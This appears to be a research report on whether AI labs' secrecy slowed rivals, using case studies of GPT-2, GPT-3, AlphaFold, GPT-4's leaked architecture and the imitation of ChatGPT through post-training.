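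More recent work treats disclosure as a choice. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modeled a lab that publishes a warning about a dangerous capability without any technical details. A rival may infer that the lab has made progress and speed up its own research if it still has a chance of catching up. If the lead looks insurmountable, the same news discourages it. As an example, Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. A leader that hides its methods but advertises its results may therefore prompt rivals to catch up sooner. It could delay their response by postponing the release. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, a lab's internal capabilities become visible to others, and profitable, only after a deployment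 lag.

Publication could also weaken the leaders' incentive to race, slowing the frontier even while it helps followers catch up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative scenario, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, all of them would slow to the 69-month pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full added risk of catastrophe. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this ideal because releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals read the findings too.

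### Predictions

If secrecy substantially delayed followers, they should have taken longer to adopt techniques the leaders withheld than techniques the leaders published in the same period that needed similar computing power. They should also have been quick to copy what they could see in the product, but slow to match methods that leave few traces in it, such as how the leaders filtered training data.

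When one follower works out a hidden method and publishes it, others that were held back by not knowing the method should match it in about the time it takes to build. If they match it almost immediately, they had probably found it already. If they take much longer, they probably lacked chips or experienced researchers.

If build time accounts for most of the lag, followers with more chips should have caught up sooner than equally skilled followers with fewer, even without the leaders' papers. If instead the leaders accumulated secrets faster than followers could work them out, the leaders should have gotten better results than followers from the same amount of computing, by a margin that grew over time.

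A slowdown at the frontier would be the hardest effect to detect, because followers could remain just as far behind the leaders. The clearest sign would be leading labs each spending heavily to find the same techniques.

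## Earlier cases: GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold

Before the GPT-4 report, leading labs often explained how they had built a model but withheld the code, the data or the trained weights. Followers had to recreate what was missing, and the time they took is a baseline for judging whether the later secrecy slowed them.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. It published a paper and the weights of a version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the training code, the dataset and the weights of the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI worried people would use the larger versions to write fake news and abusive posts. OpenAI released one of these versions in May, another in August and the full model in November.

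By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet released a full-size model, and some developers were deliberately holding back, as OpenAI was. The first public copy therefore came later than the first successful one. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling released it that same month. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, values the computing at about $50,000, which Google provided free. The team took most of its code and hyperparameters from Grover, a similar model built by another group. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its web pages, so the team devised its own rules, and its model still scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the test datasets.

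*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on interviews with AI researchers, describes a less successful attempt to replicate GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, spent about 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of Google's computing. He said the code OpenAI had released was about 80% of what he needed. But his model was much weaker than GPT-2, and one of Grover's developers thought he had trained it on too little data. Leahy considered access to computing the main obstacle, more than technical difficulty.

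### How long it took to match GPT-3

GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, so far fewer groups could afford to copy it. In 2022, Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities studied how the ability to build such a model had spread. For each of nine models, including GPT-3, he estimated when it was finished, how much computing the developer used, what that computing cost and how many people worked on the model. He also recorded what each developer had published. Seven of the nine counted as "GPT-3-like", meaning that they were trained to predict text, used at least 10²³ FLOP in training and used all their parameters for every token. Cottier relied on public sources and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

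He counted a model as a replication only if the follower trained it from scratch with the same architecture as the original and it scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

DeepMind was the first to build a better model than GPT-3. It finished Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish its own paper until December 2021, so it seemed a year and a half behind to anyone judging by papers. Cottier estimates that OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months. With that delay added to the seven months, DeepMind's capability lag was probably closer to a year.

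It took 23 months for anyone to replicate GPT-3 and share the result. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022 and gave the weights to researchers who asked for them. OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, so it only just met Cottier's definition of a replication.

DeepMind and Meta had the same GPT-3 paper to work from, so the paper cannot explain why Meta took 16 months longer than DeepMind. Meta took longer partly because it started late. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a training run of about two months, so most of Meta's 23 months had passed before the run began. A release date shows when a follower chose to build and share a model, which can be long after it was first able to.

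Cottier concluded that the cost of computing had held followers back most, and a shortage of people with the right experience second most. He estimated the two projects' costs as follows, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
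| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, mainly because Meta used newer Nvidia chips that were up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. A follower that waits two years therefore saves a lot of money whether or not the leader publishes. DeepMind's Chinchilla results, published too late for Meta to use, would have cut the computing by another factor of three.

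Cottier's totals can't show how much the GPT-3 paper saved Meta on experiments. A team with a recipe should need fewer of them, but Cottier arrived at the totals largely by assuming that a project uses about three times as much computing as its final run.

### What followers took from the GPT-3 paper

Zhang and colleagues at Meta largely copied GPT-3's architecture and hyperparameters, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. They still had to work out for themselves how to keep a run on 992 chips going. Hardware failures forced them to restart the job by hand at least 35 times. The loss also shot up several times, and they recovered by going back to an earlier saved version and lowering the learning rate. Meta then published its engineers' logbook of these problems, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-3.

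EleutherAI, an independent research collective that Leahy had helped to found, depended on the paper more. It wanted to replicate GPT-3 but got only as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about a ninth of the size, which it announced in February 2022. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) explain in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that searching for good hyperparameters at that scale was not feasible, so they used the batch size OpenAI had chosen for its largest model. OpenAI had not trained a model with 20 billion parameters, so they picked a learning rate between those it had published for its models with 13 billion and 175 billion.

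EleutherAI used public software and its own work to fill in what the paper left out. It built its training code on Megatron and DeepSpeed, free tools from Nvidia and Microsoft, and trained on the Pile, a public dataset it had assembled. Meta later used parts of the Pile for OPT-175B. When Black and colleagues compared their model with GPT-3, they called the training data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor."

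### Cottier's estimates of the effects of publication

Cottier also estimated how much difference each kind of disclosure had made.

| What developers published or withheld | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published all of GPT-3's hyperparameters | Saved 8% of the computing cost of replicating it | 1–20% |
| No public training code for such models | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months | 1–6 months |
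| No public training code for such models | Delayed OPT-175B by two weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| No large enough public dataset, or code for preparing one | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks | 1–10 weeks |
| If the papers on GPT-3 and its scaling laws had not appeared | Six months until someone else made either discovery | 1–18 months |

By these estimates, the missing code and data together delayed EleutherAI by about three of the 21 months between the GPT-3 paper and its own model. The missing code delayed Meta, which had more engineers and experience, by two weeks. This fits the prediction that secrecy delays less experienced developers more.

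The 8% figure would probably be higher today. Cottier guessed that finding good hyperparameters would take about 16% of a project's computing, relying partly on one researcher at an industry lab. He halved this because a follower without OpenAI's hyperparameters could have started from those of other published models. If all the leading labs withhold theirs, a follower has less to start from, so a paper that reveals them would save it more computing.

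The six months in the last row reflect the loss of more than the methods. Without the papers, other labs would also have lacked the news that a model this large was so capable. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped followers up, ahead of donated computing and open-source software. Since 2022, followers have still gotten that news from the leaders' products. Hiding the methods alone must therefore account for less than six months, though Cottier did not estimate how much less.

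All these figures are one analyst's judgments. Cottier warned that many of his estimates spanned a factor of ten, that he was generalizing from a few similar cases, and that many of his conclusions rested more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. In his summary he estimates that GPT-3's published hyperparameters saved EleutherAI one month, but elsewhere he says two weeks. The figures are most useful as a rough guide to size. All but the last of them are weeks or a few months, whereas the gap between GPT-3 and OPT-175B was nearly two years.

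When Cottier finished the study in December 2022, he was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed on average. He expected this partly because labs would want to keep their lead over competitors. He was right. The developers in all nine of his cases had published the architecture, training process and hyperparameters, but three months after he finished the study, OpenAI withheld all of these for GPT-4.

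### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold models predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. They are not language models, but DeepMind disclosed different things about two versions, so they show how followers coped in each case.

AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a blind test of prediction methods, by a wide margin in late 2020. DeepMind presented only the outline of its method at the conference. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five features that this outline revealed. For example, the network used attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate distant parts of a sequence, and adjusted the positions of the atoms directly instead of only predicting the distances between them. DeepMind had not yet published how the parts fitted together, so Baek and colleagues tried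 many arrangements. Their best design, RoseTTAFold, processed the sequence, the distances and the positions side by side, while AlphaFold 2 computed the positions last.

RoseTTAFold was good enough to enter a public blind test in mid-May 2021, and its paper came out in July, about seven months after the conference. RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. Baek and colleagues suggested that this could be because their hardware limited the size of their networks, because DeepMind's design was better, or because DeepMind used much more computing power for each prediction. The lack of a published AlphaFold 2 paper may therefore explain only part of the remaining gap.

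Most other groups would have taken longer. Baek and colleagues were on the team that came second at CASP14, and they already knew the problem well enough to make good use of five hints.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights in 2021, but not its training code or all the training data it had prepared. An academic project called OpenFold rebuilt both and announced its version in June 2022, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Mohammed AlQuraishi, one of its founders, said the first training run had largely succeeded. Preparing the data took four million hours of donated computing. Many other groups adapted DeepMind's weights instead.

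### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins combine with other molecules, including possible drugs. This time the paper explained the method, but DeepMind withheld the code and weights. Outsiders could use the model only through a website, which allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter complaining about these limits, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). DeepMind then promised to release the model within six months. According to Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024), it released the code on November 11 for noncommercial use only, and academics could apply for the weights.

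Other developers had started rebuilding the model from the paper. Understanding AI dates the main versions:

| Model | Developer | Release | Time since the AlphaFold 3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a company | September 2024 | 4 months |
| Boltz-1 | A lab at MIT | November 2024 | 6 months |
| Boltz-2 | The Boltz team | June 2025 | 13 months |
| OpenFold3-preview | OpenFold | October 2025 | 17 months |

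Chai-1 appeared two months before DeepMind released its code, so a capable company did not need the code to build something similar. But the early versions were only partial replications. AlQuraishi pointed out that a model could match AlphaFold 3 on one kind of molecule and do worse on another.

The first group to approach AlphaFold 2's performance took seven months working from only an outline, while the first partial copy of AlphaFold 3 took four months with a full paper. The difference may suggest that a paper saves a few months, but the evidence is weak because developers copying AlphaFold 3 could build on AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold, some had company money, and their task was different and harder.

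OpenFold took much longer than Chai Discovery, partly because it wanted to release the training data as well as the model. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 3 partly on tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's predictions, which OpenFold had to generate again. AlQuraishi estimated that the project had probably used about $17 million worth of computing, around $15 million of it to make this dataset. OpenFold knew from the AlphaFold 3 paper what data it needed, but it still had to find the computing to make it.

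## GPT-4's undisclosed design and how rivals matched it

Unlike developers rebuilding AlphaFold 3, those trying to match GPT-4 in 2023 had no paper that explained the method. They had the model's test scores, a product they could query and, within a few months, rumors about its design. Matching it took them about a year, perhaps because they didn't know how to design such a model, lacked the chips to train one, or started late.

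### What OpenAI revealed

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* included test scores, so rivals could see how far behind they were. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, while the best language model from any other developer scored 70.7%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 scored 67% and Google's PaLM 26%.

OpenAI also gave a clue to the source of this lead. It tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training based on people's ratings of the model's answers, and both versions did equally well. A rival could conclude that it needed a better pretrained model to match these scores, rather than better fine-tuning.

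OpenAI also predicted how many HumanEval coding problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. Small experiments could therefore forecast useful skills as well as the final loss.

The report did contain one specific detail about the training data. OpenAI had included some practice problems from GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, in GPT-4's pretraining. Meta later tried something similar and reported the results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Adding practice problems near the end of pretraining raised the GSM8K score of a model with eight billion parameters by 24%, but made almost no difference to one with 405 billion.

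### The leaked design

In June 2023, George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving startup, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, combined in a mixture of experts. Soumith Chintala, a founder of the PyTorch framework who then worked at Meta, replied that he "might have heard the same" and that people were sharing such information but didn't want to say it publicly. If they were right, at least one rival had a rough idea of the design within about three months of GPT-4's release.

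In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a fuller account, most of it behind a paywall. The details soon leaked, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarized them. By this account, GPT-4 had 120 layers and 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each, and used two experts at a time. OpenAI reportedly trained it on about 13 trillion tokens for about $63 million. The two accounts give different numbers of experts but nearly the same total number of parameters, since 8 × 220 billion and 16 × 111 billion are both just under 1.8 trillion.

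OpenAI has never confirmed any of this. Thompson (2023), who collected reports about the model, also quotes a Semafor article that put it at one trillion parameters. According to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024), Nvidia's chief executive showed a slide in March 2024 that mentioned a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters, and many people took this to be GPT-4.

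The leaked figures are at least consistent with other estimates. Two experts have 222 billion parameters between them, so training on 13 trillion tokens would take

6 × (222 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

plus some more for the parts of the network that every token uses. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ from the hardware and the length of the training run. But OpenAI didn't publish those either, so the agreement may only mean that both figures come from the same leak.

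### How a mixture of experts works

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token goes through the same network in a given layer. In a mixture of experts such as Beam, many layers have several of these networks, and the router scores each one for every token. The token goes only to the highest-scoring networks, and the layer adds up their outputs, usually giving more weight to those with higher scores.

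DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has layers of both kinds. Its first three are dense, and *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 396 million parameters in the feed-forward network of each. Most later layers have 257 experts with 44 million parameters each, about 11.3 billion in total. Each token uses nine of these experts, which together have the same 396 million parameters as a dense layer's network. These layers therefore hold about 28 times as many parameters as the dense ones but do almost the same amount of arithmetic for each token. The whole model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

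The design also makes a large model practical to sell, because the chips have to read every active parameter from memory to write each token. Patel and Wong calculated in the SemiAnalysis article *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023) that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips could not run a dense model with a trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second, roughly the speed of a very fast reader. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older chips, for six cents per thousand tokens. Anyone who believed GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters could therefore infer that it used only some of them at a time.

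### What was already public

Google had published most of what a rival needed to know about the architecture. Its GShard paper, from June 2020, described a 600-billion-parameter translation model that sent each token to two experts. In January 2021, its Switch Transformer paper simplified the design to one expert per token and reached 1.6 trillion parameters. GLaM, a general language model from December 2021, was closest to what OpenAI reportedly built. It had 1.2 trillion parameters and two active experts per token, and Google reported that it beat GPT-3 on average while using about a third of the training energy.

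Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, public since March 2022, told rivals how large a model to train. Under this rule, training compute is about 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². With GPT-4's estimated compute, this gives

N = √(2.1 × 10²⁵ / 120) ≈ 418 billion parameters,

and about 8.4 trillion tokens. A lab that had read Hoffmann and colleagues and had enough chips could therefore have planned a dense model on GPT-4's scale without knowing anything about GPT-4's architecture. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, was very similar to this. It had 405 billion parameters, though Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, having fitted its own scaling laws.

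Even with a leaked parameter count, rivals didn't know whether a mixture of experts would train reliably at this scale or which documents OpenAI had used.

### The models that matched GPT-4

The table lists the main models that reached GPT-4's level. The compute figures are Epoch AI's.

| Model | Announced | Architecture | Training compute (FLOP) | What the developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
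| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Reportedly a mixture of experts, 1.8 trillion parameters | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Almost nothing about its method |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | Transformer, size undisclosed | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Type of chips and general approach |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Mixture of experts, size undisclosed | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | That it used experts and took less compute than 1.0 Ultra |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Undisclosed | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | General sources of its data |
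| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Dense, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Size, compute, data filtering and training process |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Mixture of experts, 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Architecture, hyperparameters, hardware and training process |

Rivals roughly matched GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI gives the first version of GPT-4 a score of 126, with a range of 121 to 133. Claude 3 Opus scores 127, Llama 3.1 405B 129 and DeepSeek-V3 133. Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 after about a year, but by much less than the margin of error. Google had already reported results similar to GPT-4's for Gemini 1.0 Ultra nine months after GPT-4 came out.

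Epoch AI inferred the compute figures for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro from the models' benchmark scores, so those figures can't show how much compute it took to match GPT-4. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figures for Llama and DeepSeek are much more reliable because both developers published their model's size and the number of training tokens.

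### Missing design knowledge

The best evidence for this explanation is that mixtures of experts spread soon after the leak. The French company Mistral released one, Mixtral 8x7B, in December 2023, and Google announced another, Gemini 1.5 Pro, two months later. Patel and Wong thought OpenAI was hiding the architecture because others could replicate it. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon, and Google and Anthropic did so within eight months of their article.

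But Google didn't need a leak to learn about mixtures of experts, because it had done its own earlier research on them, which it said Gemini 1.5 Pro built on. Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, performed well below GPT-4. Anthropic also started with more knowledge than most followers, because its founders included former OpenAI researchers, such as Kaplan and McCandlish, who had worked on GPT-3 and its scaling laws.

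Llama 3.1 is stronger evidence against this explanation, because it matched GPT-4 without the hidden architecture. Meta chose a dense model over a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable. In Meta's own tests, Llama 3.1 405B scored 87.3% on MMLU and 51.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 85.1% on MMLU and 41.4% on GPQA. Meta attributed the improvement over earlier Llama models mainly to better data and a larger training run, and said it had changed the architecture very little.

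Llama's dense design did require more compute, about 1.8 times GPT-4's estimated total for training. It also uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, whereas GPT-4 probably uses fewer than 300 billion if the leak is right. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, and performed at least as well, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Other improvements contributed to the reduction, so the mixture of experts doesn't account for all of it. Meta itself adopted a mixture of experts in Llama 4 in 2025, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). Knowing the architecture could therefore save a follower a lot of money, but it wasn't necessary to reach GPT-4's level.

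If OpenAI had published GPT-4's architecture with the model in March 2023, rivals would have had it four months before the July leak. For a rival that believed the leak, hiding the basic design could hardly have caused a delay of more than those four months. But the leak named only a few data sources and no filtering methods, so Meta had to develop its own. It had Llama 2 judge the quality of sample web pages, used these judgments to train smaller filters that needed less compute, and chose the data mixture by testing different proportions on small models. The final mixture was about half general knowledge, a quarter math and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. A detailed paper on GPT-4's data could have spared Meta some of this work, though Meta didn't report how long it took.

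xAI, which Elon Musk announced in July 2023, after GPT-4 came out, also caught up quickly. It released Grok-2 in August 2024. *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024) describes an annual review of the field that listed Grok-2, along with models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, as equal to or slightly better than OpenAI's newer GPT-4o on some benchmarks. xAI had hired researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, who may have brought some of the unpublished knowledge with them. It also had plenty of chips, and Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-2 took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4.

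### Missing chips

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Rivals' models from the following months used much less compute, and scored lower:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ (speculative) | 119 |
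| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 121 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 125 |

Among the first four models, those that used more compute scored higher. Llama 2 used about a twenty-sixth as much compute as GPT-4, and that gap can explain why it was worse without a secret architecture. This is the best evidence that compute mattered more than design in 2023.

Some rivals that used little compute could have gotten more, however. Patel and Wong argued that spending even hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run was trivial for the largest technology companies, and noted that Meta was spending over $16 billion a year on virtual worlds. Google designs its own AI chips and used more than twice GPT-4's estimated compute to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These companies could have started a run on GPT-4's scale earlier if they had given it higher priority. Startups had to raise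 the money first. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, about five months before Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus.

The chip shortage was most serious in China. DeepSeek's chief executive said bans on shipments of advanced chips were a problem for the company, but money never had been. Even so, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, a dense model, came within a point of GPT-4's score with about a seventh of the compute. By mid-2024, a developer with good enough data and methods no longer needed as many chips as OpenAI had used to come close to GPT-4.

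### Late starts

OpenAI had a long head start. In August 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, shared a post that gave August 8, 2022 as the date GPT-4 finished training, according to *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That was more than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and seven months before it released GPT-4. Until those releases, rivals had no public evidence that a model on this scale would be so much better than earlier ones, or that so many people would pay for one.

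In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, Google set up the merged lab that finished Gemini, and it announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra eight months later. Meta began its largest training run even later. Its training data for Llama 3.1 included material up to the end of 2023, so it can't have finished preparing the data until more than nine months after GPT-4 came out. The final run took 30.8 million chip-hours, or about 80 days on the 16,000 chips Meta used. Most of the 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B therefore went to other work, including building and releasing smaller models and running the experiments that a paper from OpenAI might have shortened.

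These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a rival would have needed with complete instructions. If it had started on the day of GPT-4's release, trained for 80 days like Meta and then spent seven months on fine-tuning and testing like OpenAI, it would have finished in almost ten months. Google announced its model in nine months, and Anthropic took less than twelve, so not knowing the design probably did not delay these two labs for long. However, a lab in a hurry could have tested its model faster than OpenAI did, and both labs were already working on large models before March 2023. If they could have finished in six months with OpenAI's methods, secrecy could still account for several months of the wait.

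Starting late also had advantages. Some observers argue that later models slightly surpassed GPT-4 because their developers could use research published after OpenAI trained it. Llama 3.1 supports this argument. For part of its post-training, Meta used direct preference optimization, a way of learning from people's choices between answers without full reinforcement learning, which Stanford researchers had published in May 2023. Meta also modeled its methods for finding web pages with code and math on ones that DeepSeek had published. A follower that started a year earlier would have had neither. Other people's papers therefore made up for some of what OpenAI withheld, and rivals would probably have taken longer to catch up if everyone had stopped publishing.

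By the time most rivals caught up, GPT-4's design was no longer the best one to copy. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, though he thought this could be wrong by a factor of two. He gave several reasons why models had shrunk, including the move to Chinchilla's rule, longer training of smaller models, and distillation from larger ones. Llama 3.3, a dense model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in December 2024, outperformed the original GPT-4. A rival that had faithfully copied the leaked design that month would have had a model that was worse than Llama 3.3 and about 25 times as large.

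## Unpublished post-training methods and the quality of open chat models, 2023–2024

To compete with ChatGPT, rivals needed a strong pretrained model and had to turn it into an assistant that people liked using. In March 2022, almost nine months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published a detailed account of how to do this, but it published nothing comparable about ChatGPT itself.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

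A pretrained model often fails to do what its user asks, because it has learned only to continue text. For example, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 by post-training, wrote the story.

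OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some that the contractors wrote.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and did this for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score, r. For each pair, training reduces the loss

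−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference in scores into the probability that a person would prefer y_w. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.1.

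In the last step, InstructGPT answered about 31,000 customer prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusted InstructGPT so that its answers would score higher. A model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as InstructGPT moved away from the version that had only imitated the contractors. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, which prevented most of the decline in other skills.

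The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT, the first and last steps together took less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3, so a developer that had enough compute to pretrain a model could easily run these steps.

The data was harder to replace. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Such tasks made up only about 18% of OpenAI's customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. OpenAI published its formulas and the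 size of each dataset, but not the customers' prompts or the contractors' answers and rankings. A developer without a popular product had no obvious way to collect similar prompts.

### What followers did not know

In early 2023, a follower could read about the three steps, but not about how the leaders had since extended them. It did not know how many human comparisons they now used, how they balanced conversation, code and math in the training data, or how many times they repeated the process. The InstructGPT paper said a developer could repeat the last two steps, but OpenAI had collected most of its comparisons on models from the first step, so the paper gave little evidence of how much further rounds would help.

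Followers could get some human preference comparisons for free. Anthropic had released about 166,000 from its work on helpful and harmless assistants, and OpenAI had released about 190,000 from earlier projects on summarization and on answering questions using web searches. Even so, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) complained in *Llama 2* that the fine-tuning behind products like ChatGPT was expensive and often hard to reproduce, which held back alignment research.

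### Copying ChatGPT's answers

The first open chat models avoided the problem by learning from OpenAI's products. In March 2023, a Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's pretrained model LLaMA on 52,000 demonstrations of instruction following. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) reported that the resulting model behaved much like OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in a preliminary test and cost less than $600 to reproduce.

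Later that month, a team from several universities released Vicuna. They had fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, according to The Decoder's *Vicuna*. The training cost about $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that the model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge, though the team called this test "fun and non-scientific". Many people in the industry concluded that the closed labs would soon have no advantage. If a few hundred dollars could buy most of ChatGPT's quality, keeping the post-training method secret had achieved almost nothing.

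Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley (2023) tested this conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

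Tests with correct answers gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Training the models to imitate ChatGPT broadly made them worse at answering factual questions and did not improve their scores on coding or the MMLU exam. Adding more of the same data did not help. The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time when it answered again. In one example, the imitation model answered a question about reinforcement learning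 with ChatGPT's layout and confidence, but everything it said was wrong. The crowd workers often missed such errors.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the main weakness of open chat models was their underlying pretrained models, since moving to a larger LLaMA steadily improved the scores. They thought fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it gained in pretraining. They added that a company relying on its own fine-tuning data and someone else's pretrained model would be easy to copy. However, their largest model had only 13 billion parameters, and they used only the simplest kind of imitation. Training on the narrow dataset in the last row of the table closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller LLaMA and almost two-thirds for the larger one. This suggests that a follower could copy abilities too if it collected the right examples for each. Developers later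 did this on a large scale for reasoning models.

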